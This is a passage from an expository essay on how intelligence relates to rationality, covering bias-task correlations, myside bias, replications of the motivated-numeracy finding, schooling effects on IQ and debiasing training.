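Going by the correlations that Burgoyne and his colleagues report, an equally weighted total of the other three tests correlates with Raven's matrices at 0.41, but including the dropped test lowers this to 0.26. The researchers had some reason to drop it, since one problem, about how likely it was that a casino's face-recognition alarm had caught a real card counter, omitted the false-alarm rate needed to work out the answer. But the taxi and breathalyser problems supplied all the necessary numbers. The researchers also dropped the test because of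 its correlations, so the 0.54 figure covers only tests whose results already agreed.

### Unreliable tests and narrow samples

The reliabilities in the table explain some of the differences between the tests' correlations with Raven's matrices, which were 0.39 for conjunctions, 0.33 for stereotypes and 0.19 for the card task. The matrices had a reliability of 0.81, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.39 / √(0.69 × 0.81), or 0.52, for conjunctions and 0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81), or 0.54, for stereotypes. Measurement error therefore explains the gap between these two tests. The corrected figure for the card task is only 0.26, so unreliability can't be the main reason for its low correlation. The main reason may be that the problems are hard, because a test on which most people score zero can't distinguish between those people.

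Narrow samples lower correlations for a different reason. A correlation of 0.54 in the general population means that g accounts for 29% of the variance in rationality and everything else for 71%. If a university's students have IQs with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the variance due to g shrinks to (10/15)², or 44%, of its former size, from 29 units to 13. The other 71 units stay the same, so g now accounts for 13 of 84 units, or about 15%. The correlation falls to 0.39, even though g affects reasoning in the same way as before.

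Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the correlation in the general population, but they have to know how widely IQs vary among both students and the general population. They also have to assume that ability makes as much difference among less able people as it does among students. If a certain level of ability is enough for most bias tasks, and nearly all students are above it, the corrected correlation will still be too low.

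Burgoyne and his colleagues avoided most of this problem by recruiting people outside the university. But combining students from a selective technical university with other residents of a large city could have given their sample a wider spread of ability than the general population has, which would make 0.54 slightly too high.

### Attention control

Four of the ten ability tests measured attention control, the ability to keep to a goal when an automatic response gets in the way. In one, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and a letter then appears on the other side for a tenth of a second. Anyone who looks at the asterisk is likely to miss the letter. In another, the Stroop test, people have to name the colour of the letters when a word such as "RED" is printed in blue.

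The attention control tests involve no probabilities, but they resemble bias tasks in that the first response that comes to mind is often wrong. Attention control correlated with the rationality factor at 0.49, working memory at 0.44 and fluid intelligence at 0.56. Controlling for attention control reduced the correlation for working memory to 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the correlation for fluid intelligence to 0.32.

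Working memory predicts rationality, plausibly because both require people to control their attention. In bias tasks, people have to hold back a tempting answer while they work out a better one. Stanovich calls this step override and assigns the capacity for it to the algorithmic mind, which IQ tests measure. The results are consistent with his view, since attention control and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.85. But they also suggest that IQ tests already capture most of the ability to resist a lure. If bias tasks measure something that IQ tests miss, it is more likely to be whether people notice the lure or know the relevant rule.

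However, the distinction between attention control and fluid intelligence depended on which attention tests were included. The two latent variables at first correlated at 0.93, not significantly different from 1. Burgoyne and his colleagues could separate them only by removing the attention test that correlated most strongly with the fluid intelligence tests. With other attention tests, the 0.32 might have been quite different.

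More intelligent people may also need to override a wrong intuition less often. Burgoyne and his colleagues cite an experiment by Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to give the right answer intuitively. In Stanovich's scheme, this happens when someone knows a rule so well that it comes to mind at once.

### Whether resisting one bias goes with resisting others

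If rationality were one ability, people who avoided the sunk-cost effect would also tend to avoid anchoring and overconfidence. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested this in *Individual differences in cognitive biases* with 243 undergraduates and seven biases: anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, outcome bias, the sunk-cost effect and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was.

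The students showed all the biases, but the correlations between biases were all below 0.20. The biases also correlated at less than 0.25 with fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, the CRT and two questionnaires on thinking dispositions. The researchers found two common factors but doubted that these would replicate in other data. They concluded that a single factor of rationality was not plausible.

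Poor measurement can produce low correlations like these. To rule this out, Teovanović (2016) wrote an average of dozens of items per bias, as he explains in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a plain-language summary of the study. All the scales except the one for hindsight bias had reliabilities above 0.70. With reliabilities of 0.70, correcting for measurement error raises a correlation of 0.20 to only 0.29, which is 8% of the variance. The students were probably a narrow sample, which can also lower correlations, but the sample would have to be extremely narrow for the true correlations to be high.

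Teovanović considers the result unsurprising. He argues that what counts as rational depends on both the person and the situation, and that different biases arise in different situations, so they need not be closely related to people's general capacities. This is close to Gigerenzer's position, though Teovanović reaches it from data on individual differences.

Adding the biases together would not raise the correlation to 0.54 either. If the seven biases correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.15 on average and with one another at 0.10, both within the limits the study reports, their total would correlate with fluid intelligence at 0.31. The higher figure that Burgoyne and his colleagues found is therefore partly due to their choice of tests. Two of them, conjunctions and stereotypes, were very similar, with a correlation of 0.49, or about 0.87 after correction for unreliability.

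Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, reached a less negative conclusion from two further studies. In both, a single factor described the data best, but it accounted for only a modest part of the differences between people. It correlated most strongly with numeracy and with actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to look for reasons against one's own view and to change one's mind. Erceg and colleagues say that bias tasks share very little, and that numeracy and open-mindedness largely explain what the tasks do share.

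This finding gives some support to both Stanovich and Ritchie. Numeracy correlates with g, while actively open-minded thinking is a disposition that Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. In other studies, though, dispositions have added little. West, Toplak and Stanovich found in 2008 that dispositions explained 3% of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained.

Another possibility is that the tasks all draw on caution about one's own answers. According to Burgoyne and his colleagues, a 2016 study by Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to evidence as it accumulated and how much of it they needed before deciding. People who had higher fluid intelligence, gave evidence less weight and needed more of it did better on reasoning tests. Together, these three traits fully explained the correlations among the tests.

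Other researchers still find a general factor of rational thinking. Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four subtests, including cognitive reflection and resistance to belief bias, and their analysis supported a general factor alongside more specific skills. Such results depend on which tasks researchers include. In *Dimensions of Decision Making*, Ceschi et al. (2019) complain that earlier studies used few bias tasks and that the one-factor and two-factor solutions in those studies were based more on theory than on evidence.

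A weak common factor limits what we can learn about someone from a single rationality score. If two biases correlate at 0.15 and both scores follow a bell curve, 45% of people who are better than average at resisting one are worse than average at resisting the other. For two typical mental tests that correlate at 0.40, the figure is 37%. A total score can still predict how many mistakes a person will make overall, but it predicts poorly which mistakes they will make.

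### How much of the CRT is ability

The CRT correlates with ability more strongly than most bias tasks do. In *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) ran a series of meta-analyses with up to 44 samples and 20,307 people. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variance in cognitive reflection, and they found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. Results were similar for versions of the test that use words instead of numbers.

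The verbal result is particularly informative because critics often object that the CRT correlates with ability only because it involves arithmetic. The 69% also fits the loading of 0.70 from Bates's twin study, which Dolan reports as evidence that rationality is closely tied to general intelligence. If the CRT's reliability were about 0.7, that loading would mean that g accounts for 70% of the non-error variance.

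In the adversarial collaboration, the CRT predicted judgements better than an equally hard mathematics test. Meyer and colleagues also collected two responses to each problem, which helped them separate people who fell for the intuition from people who lacked the mathematics. Their finding and the meta-analyses can both be true, although they appear to conflict. If ability accounts for 69% of the differences in cognitive reflection, 31% remains, and a small part of a test can matter a lot for predicting certain outcomes. Otero and her colleagues did not find a factor in that remainder, but a habit of checking one's answers could still be there if it is too weak, or too closely correlated with ability, for their method to detect.

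### A person with an IQ of 130

If IQ and rationality both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.54, about 10% of people with an IQ of 130 are less rational than the population average. An IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, so people with that IQ are on average 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 standard deviations above the mean in rationality. They vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²), or 0.84. The population average is therefore 1.08 / 0.84 = 1.28 of these smaller standard deviations below the group's own average, and about 10% of the group falls below that point.

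The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, in which rationality has the same scale as IQ:

| Correlation | Average rationality at an IQ of 130 | Chance of below-average rationality | Chance of 130 or more in rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 107.5 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.54 | 116 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.695 | 121 | 3% | 20% |

Every row except the top one can apply to the same person. Someone with an IQ of 130 may have a 30% chance of scoring below average on one bias task but only a 3% chance of doing so on the whole CART. Dysrationalia is common if the word means falling for one bias despite a high IQ, but rare if it means being below average in most kinds of reasoning.

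Intelligence and rationality are generally correlated. Studies have found correlations of 0.5 or more in students and in more varied adults, using both total scores and latent variables. A lack of correlation is plausible only for some individual biases, mainly when people see one version of a problem, and even there the true correlation may be small rather than zero. In a sample of 243, a true correlation of 0.15 could easily produce an observed correlation anywhere between 0.02 and 0.27.

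The more modest claim, that the correlation is well below 1, is much better supported. The support is strongest for single biases and for the latent variables that Burgoyne and his colleagues estimated. The claim is more debatable for the CART total, because the correlation of 0.695 would be higher with perfectly reliable tests. But even with a correlation of 0.695, four out of five people with an IQ of 130 are less exceptional in rationality than in intelligence.

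A person can also be more rational than average without being rational. In the Atlanta study, people two standard deviations above the mean on Raven's matrices would be expected to solve about 3.8 of the seven conjunction problems, compared with 2.3 for the average participant and 3.5 for someone answering by coin toss.

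## Whether intelligent people are less biased towards their own side

The best evidence that part of rationality is unrelated to intelligence comes from research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinion. The bias affects even tasks that seem purely logical, such as judging whether an argument is valid. In his Quillette essay *The Bias That Divides Us*, Stanovich writes that liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognise a valid argument for legalising marijuana, while conservatives find it easier to recognise a valid argument that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus.

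### Measuring myside bias

In the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list arguments about a disputed issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments in total, but intelligence was a much weaker predictor of how many they listed against their own position. Paul Klaczynski later asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some with conclusions they agreed with and some with conclusions they disliked. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be harsher on the conclusions they disliked.

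Stanovich and West tested the bias on a larger scale in 2007. Students reported their sex, whether they smoked, how much they drank and how religious they were. They then judged a disputed factual claim related to each of these, such as the claim that second-hand smoke damages health or that being religious makes people more honest. Stanovich and West did not tell them to set their own situation aside.

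As in their study of dangerous cars, Stanovich and West measured bias by the gap between groups and compared that gap in more and less able students. If non-smokers rate their agreement that second-hand smoke is harmful at 5.2 out of 6, and smokers rate theirs at 4.6, the gap is 0.6. Stronger overall agreement among more able students wouldn't by itself show less bias, because if smokers and non-smokers both moved up by half a point, the gap would still be 0.6.

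Stanovich and West made eight such comparisons in two experiments with 1,484 students and found very little evidence that the more able students were less biased. Thinking dispositions made little difference either. They also looked at 15 policy questions, such as whether the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism, and the bias was not smaller among the more able half of the students on any of them. In the car study, the bias was as large among students above the median in ability as among those below it.

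The narrow range of ability among students could weaken a real correlation but would not reduce it to zero, so random error is a bigger concern. If 742 students were split evenly into drinkers and non-drinkers, and each group evenly into more and less able students, the difference in bias between the more and less able halves would have a margin of error of about 0.29 standard deviations. If the bias were really 0.5 standard deviations in the less able half and 0.3 in the more able half, a single comparison would usually miss the difference. The case for a zero correlation therefore depends on many comparisons giving the same result.

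A gap between groups is also an imperfect measure of bias. Smokers may doubt the dangers of second-hand smoke because they smoke, but people who already doubted them may have been more willing to start.

### When ability does help

Ability does help people ignore their beliefs when told to. More able students do better on logic problems with hard-to-believe conclusions, where they are instructed to assume that the premises are true even if they seem false.

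In a typical study of myside bias, by contrast, students grade the quality of other students' reasoning about abortion without being told to set their own views aside. They give higher grades to reasoning they agree with, and students with high ability do this as much as the rest. Stanovich concludes that intelligent people are better able to set an opinion aside but no more likely to see that they should. This is again the difference between best and usual performance. Outside a courtroom, people are rarely told to set their opinions aside.

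Someone who is very biased on one issue is not necessarily very biased on an unrelated one. Stanovich therefore attributes the bias to the content of particular beliefs, some of which people defend more fiercely than others, rather than to a general tendency in the person. If he is right, there is no stable trait for intelligence to correlate with, so the correlation would be near zero. It would be misleading to say that intelligent people therefore lack a separate skill of fairness that other people have.

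### The bias blind spot

People also tend to think that they are less biased than others, an error called the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several classic biases to students and asked how likely they and the average student were to fall for each one. The blind spot is the rating students gave the average student minus the rating they gave themselves.

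Students showed a blind spot for many of the biases, and more able students did not have smaller blind spots. The researchers wrote that "if anything, a larger bias blind spot was associated with higher cognitive ability", which suggests a weak positive correlation. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

*The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues said twice that more able people are less prone to most biases. The post corrects a *New Yorker* account of this research, which claimed that smart people are more prone to biases in general.

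The correction also makes the blind spot harder to interpret. If intelligent people are less prone to most biases, an intelligent student who claims to be less biased than average may be right, yet psychologists would still count the claim as a blind spot. A group average can show that students overrate themselves, since most of them cannot be less biased than the typical student, but it does not show which students are wrong.

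The claim that able people are less biased has less support for myside bias. Kling, in *Myside Bias*, quotes Stanovich's view that this bias "sets a trap for the cognitively sophisticated". Able people are used to thinking, correctly, that they are less biased than others, but they wrongly assume that this is also true of their political opinions. They are likely to believe that they reasoned their way to these opinions, when in fact they took them from their social group or adopted them because they suited their temperament.

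### Whether ability makes partisan bias worse

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argued that ability can even increase political bias. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), they tested 1,111 American adults. They used nine problems, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, to measure numeracy, which is skill at reasoning with numbers and a readiness to use it. Numeracy correlates with IQ but is not the same thing.

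Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The right answer is that users were more likely to get worse, since 75% of them got better, compared with 84% of non-users. People can easily conclude that the cream works if they only compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better.

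Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as data on gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime fell from cities where it rose. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants in each version, so the correct reading of the gun data supported the usual liberal view, that a ban reduces crime, for some participants and the usual conservative view for others. Each person saw only one of the four tables.

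Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why people disagree about scientific evidence. If people disagree because they cannot follow the evidence, more numerate people should agree more. If people are protecting their standing among those who share their values, more numerate people may disagree more, because they can use their skill selectively. They accept the answer a quick look at the table suggests if they like it, but look harder and find the mistake if they don't. Less numerate people may also look harder at an answer they dislike, but they are less likely to find the mistake.

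The task was difficult, and 59% of participants got it wrong. On the skin-cream tables, numerate people did better whatever their politics. On the gun tables, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many percentage points more likely a person who solved seven numeracy problems was to be right than one who solved three:

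| | Data show that the ban reduced crime | Data show that the ban increased crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 3 | 21 |

The estimates of 3 and 11 were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The advantage of having data that supported one's own side was 25 percentage points for less numerate people and 45 for more numerate people.

The gap grew with numeracy because more numerate people read the data much more accurately when the answer suited them, but little or no more accurately when it didn't. Numeracy did not make anyone's reading significantly less accurate, although people often summarise this result by saying that clever people are better at fooling themselves. The gap grew by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4.

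### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2021, Emil Persson and his colleagues ran a preregistered replication, committing to their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Yu and Opfer describe it in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) as a large study with inconsistent findings, so it is evidence against the original result but does not clearly refute it.

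Other attempts mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list six failures, three mixed results (they count Persson's as one of these) and one independent success, in Australia. Kahan had argued that the failures might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and that a fair test needed a sample of ordinary Americans.

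Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the US population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel would meet Kahan's criticism. They kept the numbers in the table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether the answer suited their politics (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). Kahan's theory predicts a second coefficient close to zero.

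On gun control, the original topic, the result was the opposite of Kahan's. The less numerate half of participants were 19 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate half. This would mean that ability reduces the bias, but with fewer than 500 people on each topic, the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Taxes were the only topic where the pattern resembled Kahan's, and that result was not significant either.

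The effects of political identity and prior belief are easy to confuse in these experiments. A liberal may misread the gun data out of loyalty to other liberals, or because they already expect a ban to reduce crime. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their opinions beforehand, so they could estimate the two effects separately. The effect of identity was 8 percentage points and that of prior belief was 6, and neither changed with numeracy.

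Yu and Opfer studied 1,000 adults recruited online and got a different result. The gap grew with numeracy when they classified people by their prior attitude to the issue, but not when they classified them by political identity. This evidence is weaker than it might seem, because Yu and Opfer preregistered the study only after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants.

Some researchers have found no political gap. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every one. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook studied beliefs about controversial scientific topics and found that better reasoners were generally more likely to accept the scientific view, with very little sign that they used their ability to defend their politics.

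*Motivated reasoning about climate change* shows why the choice of measure matters. Participants compared two invented studies about global warming with opposite results. More numerate people treated the two more evenly, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that agreed with their own attitude.

The bias also depends on how hard the arithmetic is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked people whether Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism, again using a table of invented numbers. When participants saw the same table a second time, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages, so that people only had to compare them, reduced it substantially. Participants may therefore have relied on their beliefs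 partly because working out the answer took too much effort.

If that explanation is right, numerate people should be less biased, since they find the calculation easier. Stagnaro and colleagues found weak evidence of this for gun control but not across their five topics. Gustafsson and colleagues, who reviewed earlier experiments, also conclude that numeracy seems to help people reach the right answer without affecting the bias.

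The claim that ability makes political bias worse has therefore held up poorly. The claim that ability leaves the bias unchanged has held up better, and the American panel strengthens it because its members varied far more in ability than Stanovich and West's students did. Numerate people in the panel were no more even-handed than others, but they still interpreted unwelcome data more accurately.

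### Whether myside bias is irrational

Treating unwelcome evidence more sceptically is sometimes reasonable. Suppose you are 95% sure that a vaccine is safe because it has passed many trials. A website you think is 80% likely to be reliable reports that the vaccine is unsafe. Assume a reliable site is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one is right half the time.

A reliable site would report danger with a probability of only 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, by your own estimate of the vaccine's safety. An unreliable site would do so with a probability of 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the site is reliable falls to

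0.8 × 0.095 / (0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.43.

Someone who is only 5% sure the vaccine is safe, and who starts with the same 80% trust in the site, would raise that trust to 88% after the same report. A psychologist who asked you both to rate the site would find a large myside bias, even though you had both followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Under Bayes' rule, both of you should still take account of the report. Your confidence that the vaccine is safe should fall from 95% to 76%, and the other person's from 5% to about 1%. Dismissing the report entirely would be an error, but a rating of the site would not reveal it.

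Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that researchers need a model of the best possible reasoning before they can measure bias, because an experimenter's intuition about what is rational can differ from what that model predicts. In his 2019 doctoral thesis, *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, Tappin similarly concludes that researchers need evidence of systematic departures from a well-specified standard to call reasoning biased. He found the evidence too weak to decide whether political identity biases beliefs or whether cognitive ability makes any such bias worse.

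Kahan and colleagues defend the bias on other grounds. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime or the law, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. Forming the opinion one's group expects may therefore be instrumentally rational, meaning that it serves one's goals, although society suffers if everyone does it. The resulting beliefs may still not fit the evidence, so this defence does not make them epistemically rational. It also led Kahan and colleagues to expect the most able people to be the most polarised, but later studies have mostly not found this.

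In his 2021 book, Stanovich accepts that people may use their existing beliefs to judge new evidence if those beliefs rest on evidence themselves. Someone who has read ten sound studies of gun bans has good reason to doubt an eleventh that contradicts them. But many political opinions are what he calls convictions, which come from a person's values and group loyalties and are hard to test with evidence. He considers it irrational to let a conviction determine how one judges a factual question that evidence could settle. For instance, the belief that governments should leave people alone does not help someone judge whether a particular law reduced crime.

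The philosopher Neil Levy reviewed the book in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective and questioned whether myside bias is irrational. Stanovich replied there. His distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to the experiments. The gap between smokers and non-smokers does not show how much of either group's opinion comes from evidence and how much from convenience. If more intelligent people had better reasons for their opinions, the same gap would be more justified for them, and the zero correlation would hide an advantage in rationality.

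The gun-control table avoids much of this difficulty because people have to work out what the numbers show, not whether bans work. Someone who cannot do the calculation might sensibly guess that the study found what they would expect. People who can do it don't need to guess, yet across Stagnaro and colleagues' five topics, more numerate people were as likely as everyone else to do worse when the answer went against their politics.

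## Whether raising intelligence makes people more rational

A correlation between IQ and rationality does not show whether becoming more intelligent would make someone reason more rationally, or whether learning to avoid biases would raise their IQ.

### Differences between people and changes in one person

Suppose three people try ten bias problems. Each statistics course they have taken is worth two right answers, and IQ itself makes no difference:

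| | IQ | Statistics courses | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 110 | 3 | 6 |

IQ correlates perfectly with the number of right answers, but only because people with higher IQs took more courses. Ann would still get two right if her IQ rose from 90 to 110 and she took no more courses, but she would get six right if she took two more courses and her IQ stayed the same.

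Conversely, a weak correlation can hide a large effect. Suppose that on a longer test, each extra IQ point adds one point to anyone's score. IQs in the sample have a standard deviation of only 2, while everything else that affects scores has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is 2 / √(2² + 10²), or about 0.20, so ability seems to matter little. Yet raising anyone's IQ by ten points would add ten points to their score, about one standard deviation.

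### How much schooling raises IQ

The best-supported way to raise IQ scores is more schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. More intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would credit schools with differences that already existed. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies with one of three designs that try to remove this problem:

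| Comparison | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| People with more and less education, adjusting for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The largest figure comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed them into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others.

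Even the smallest figure may be too high. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, and one later goes to university. Because a single test contains error and universities select able people, the one who went was probably already the more able. Adjusting for the test score removes only part of that difference, and the rest looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this in data on British people born in 1970, and also allowed for the adult test's poor ability to distinguish between high scorers. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education, or 1.2 points for a three-year degree.

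Studies of laws that lengthened compulsory schooling avoid the problem of selection, but their results apply mainly to people who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could. In Norway, a reform introduced in different areas at different times raised men's IQ scores by an average of 3.7 points per additional year of schooling.

A higher IQ score does not necessarily mean higher general intelligence (g). *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes schooling as mainly meant to train particular knowledge and skills, though it may also improve memory and reasoning by teaching better strategies or giving them more exercise. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to separate these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, using data on older people in Scotland. In the best-fitting model, schooling improved specific skills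 without raising g. If that is right, even schooling, the most reliable way of raising IQ scores, does not fully test what would happen if g rose.

### Whether schooling improves decisions

The meta-analysis covers cognitive tests but not bias tasks. The closest evidence on rationality comes from economists, who usually measure how consistent a person's choices are.

Suppose someone spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost £1 and pears £2, although 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost £8. The prices then swap, and they spend £10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, although their earlier basket would now cost £8. Each time, they pay extra for the basket they turned down the other time, so no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases. Choi, Kariv and colleagues describe an index, from 0 to 1, of how consistent a person's choices are. Subtracting the index from 1 gives the largest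 share of their income that the person could be wasting through inconsistency. The fruit buyer's index is 0.8, so they waste at most 20%.

In Malawi, researchers randomly offered girls at secondary school a year of financial support. Neuroscience News' *Education Improves Decision Making Ability* reports that the girls who received it missed less school, dropped out less often and did better in a qualifying exam. Four years later, their choices were also more consistent. Because the offer was random, earlier differences in ability are unlikely to explain this. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for changes in cognitive skills, which suggests that schooling made the girls' choices more rational in some way other than by raising their ability. But if the researchers' tests missed part of the gain in ability, that gain could still explain some of the effect.

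A study of a school reform in England found a different result. In 1972, the government raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, gave 25 choices involving risk and real money to 2,700 people born within three years of that date. The reform had increased qualifications and income, but they found no effect on the quality of decisions.

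The same reform does seem to have improved some mental abilities. Gorman (2023), in *Does Schooling Have Lasting Effects on Cognitive Function?*, found that staying in school until 16 raised working memory at ages 48 to 60 by a third to half of a standard deviation, but found little evidence of gains in verbal fluency or skill with numbers. She also cites a study of volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database, in which the extra year slightly raised scores on logic puzzles.

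The English study of decisions was probably too small to show whether any rise in ability also made people more rational. Suppose the extra year of school raised IQ by 2.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, and that the correlation of 0.54 in the Atlanta study arose entirely because intelligence improves rationality. Rationality would then rise by about 0.075 standard deviations among those who stayed in school because of the law. Gorman estimates that they were roughly a third of the people affected, so the average across that whole group would rise by only 0.025. A comparison of two groups of 1,350 people has a margin of error of about 0.075, three times that rise. The null result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from schooling, but very little evidence against an effect of intelligence on rationality.

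Cole, Paulson and Shastry (2014), in *Smart Money?*, used differences between US states' compulsory schooling laws and found evidence that education increased investment and greatly reduced bankruptcies and home repossessions. Education may have improved people's decisions, but it also leads to better-paid jobs, and people who earn more are less likely to go bankrupt even if their decisions are no better.

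None of these studies tested the same people for both IQ and a range of biases before and after extra schooling. The Malawi experiment comes closest, because it tracked changes in cognitive skills and also measured rationality. Consistency is also only one part of rationality.

### The twentieth-century rise in scores

Average IQ scores rose by around three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Over fifty years, that is about 15 points, or one standard deviation. If this had been a rise in general intelligence, and if the correlation of 0.54 were causal, average rationality would have risen by 0.54 standard deviations. About 70% of people at the end of the period would have been more rational than the average person at the start.

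Researchers can't check that prediction for most of the century, because the tests of rationality are too new. Wason published his card task in 1966, the Linda problem dates from the early 1980s, and the Cognitive Reflection Test from 2005. Nobody knows how a representative group of adults in 1920 would have answered them. Using the old problems on new samples is also difficult now, because many people have already seen the bat-and-ball puzzle.

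Scores rose most on abstract puzzles such as Raven's matrices and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic, which gives some reason to doubt that all reasoning improved equally. Flynn thought that people had become used to classifying things by abstract categories. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while someone today would say that both are mammals. Classifying things this way raises IQ scores, but it would not by itself enable anyone to use a base rate.

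Even if reasoning did improve, higher intelligence might not have been the cause. Gorman lists more education, more demanding jobs, better nutrition and women's entry into paid work as possible influences on the rise in test scores. Several of these could have improved reasoning directly. For example, a clerk who learned to read statistical tables at work might have become better at judging evidence whether or not the job also raised her IQ.

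### Training people to avoid biases

Training can reduce biases without first raising intelligence. Carey Morewedge and his colleagues tested two kinds of training in two experiments published in 2015. Some participants watched an instructional video, and others played a computer game that let them practise and gave them personal feedback. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, favouring evidence for a hypothesis one already holds, and attributing behaviour to a person's character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people are like oneself.

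The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both times. The improvement extended to kinds of problems that the training had not included.

Morewedge and his colleagues measured biases, not IQ, but a rise in IQ is very unlikely to explain the reduction in bias. If about 1,000 hours in school raise IQ by one to five points, an hour at the same rate would raise it by at most 0.005 points. The training had medium to large effects, and psychologists conventionally call half a standard deviation a medium effect. When IQ correlates with a bias at 0.25, people with IQs of 100 and 130 differ on that bias by an average of half a standard deviation, which is about as much as a short course can reduce it.

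These results fit Stanovich's idea that people often have enough reasoning capacity for bias tasks but lack the right rule or don't notice when to use it. A 1988 study of graduate students by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett also fits this idea. Students of psychology and medicine became better at applying statistical ideas to everyday problems during their courses, but students of chemistry did not. The chemistry students were also able people doing demanding work, so what the other students learned mattered more here than the amount of mental exercise.

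It is less certain that training against biases helps people outside tests. A trained person may do better on a test only because they recognise the type of question and remember what the trainer wanted. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge reduced this risk by hiding the test in the coursework of 290 graduate students. The students had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the timetable determined whether they were trained before or after it. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that agreed with the initial hypothesis.

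That result comes from one study of one decision. Hans Korteling and his colleagues reviewed the research in 2021 and found only about a dozen adequate studies of whether training lasts or transfers, nearly all of them about whether it lasts. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. These experiments also do not show whether people's IQ rises after they become less biased, although there is no obvious reason why a lesson on anchoring would help with matrix puzzles.

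### What made forecasters accurate

Forecasting tournaments test reasoning about real events whose outcomes later become public. The largest was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 with funding from a research agency of the American intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on 1 June 2012.

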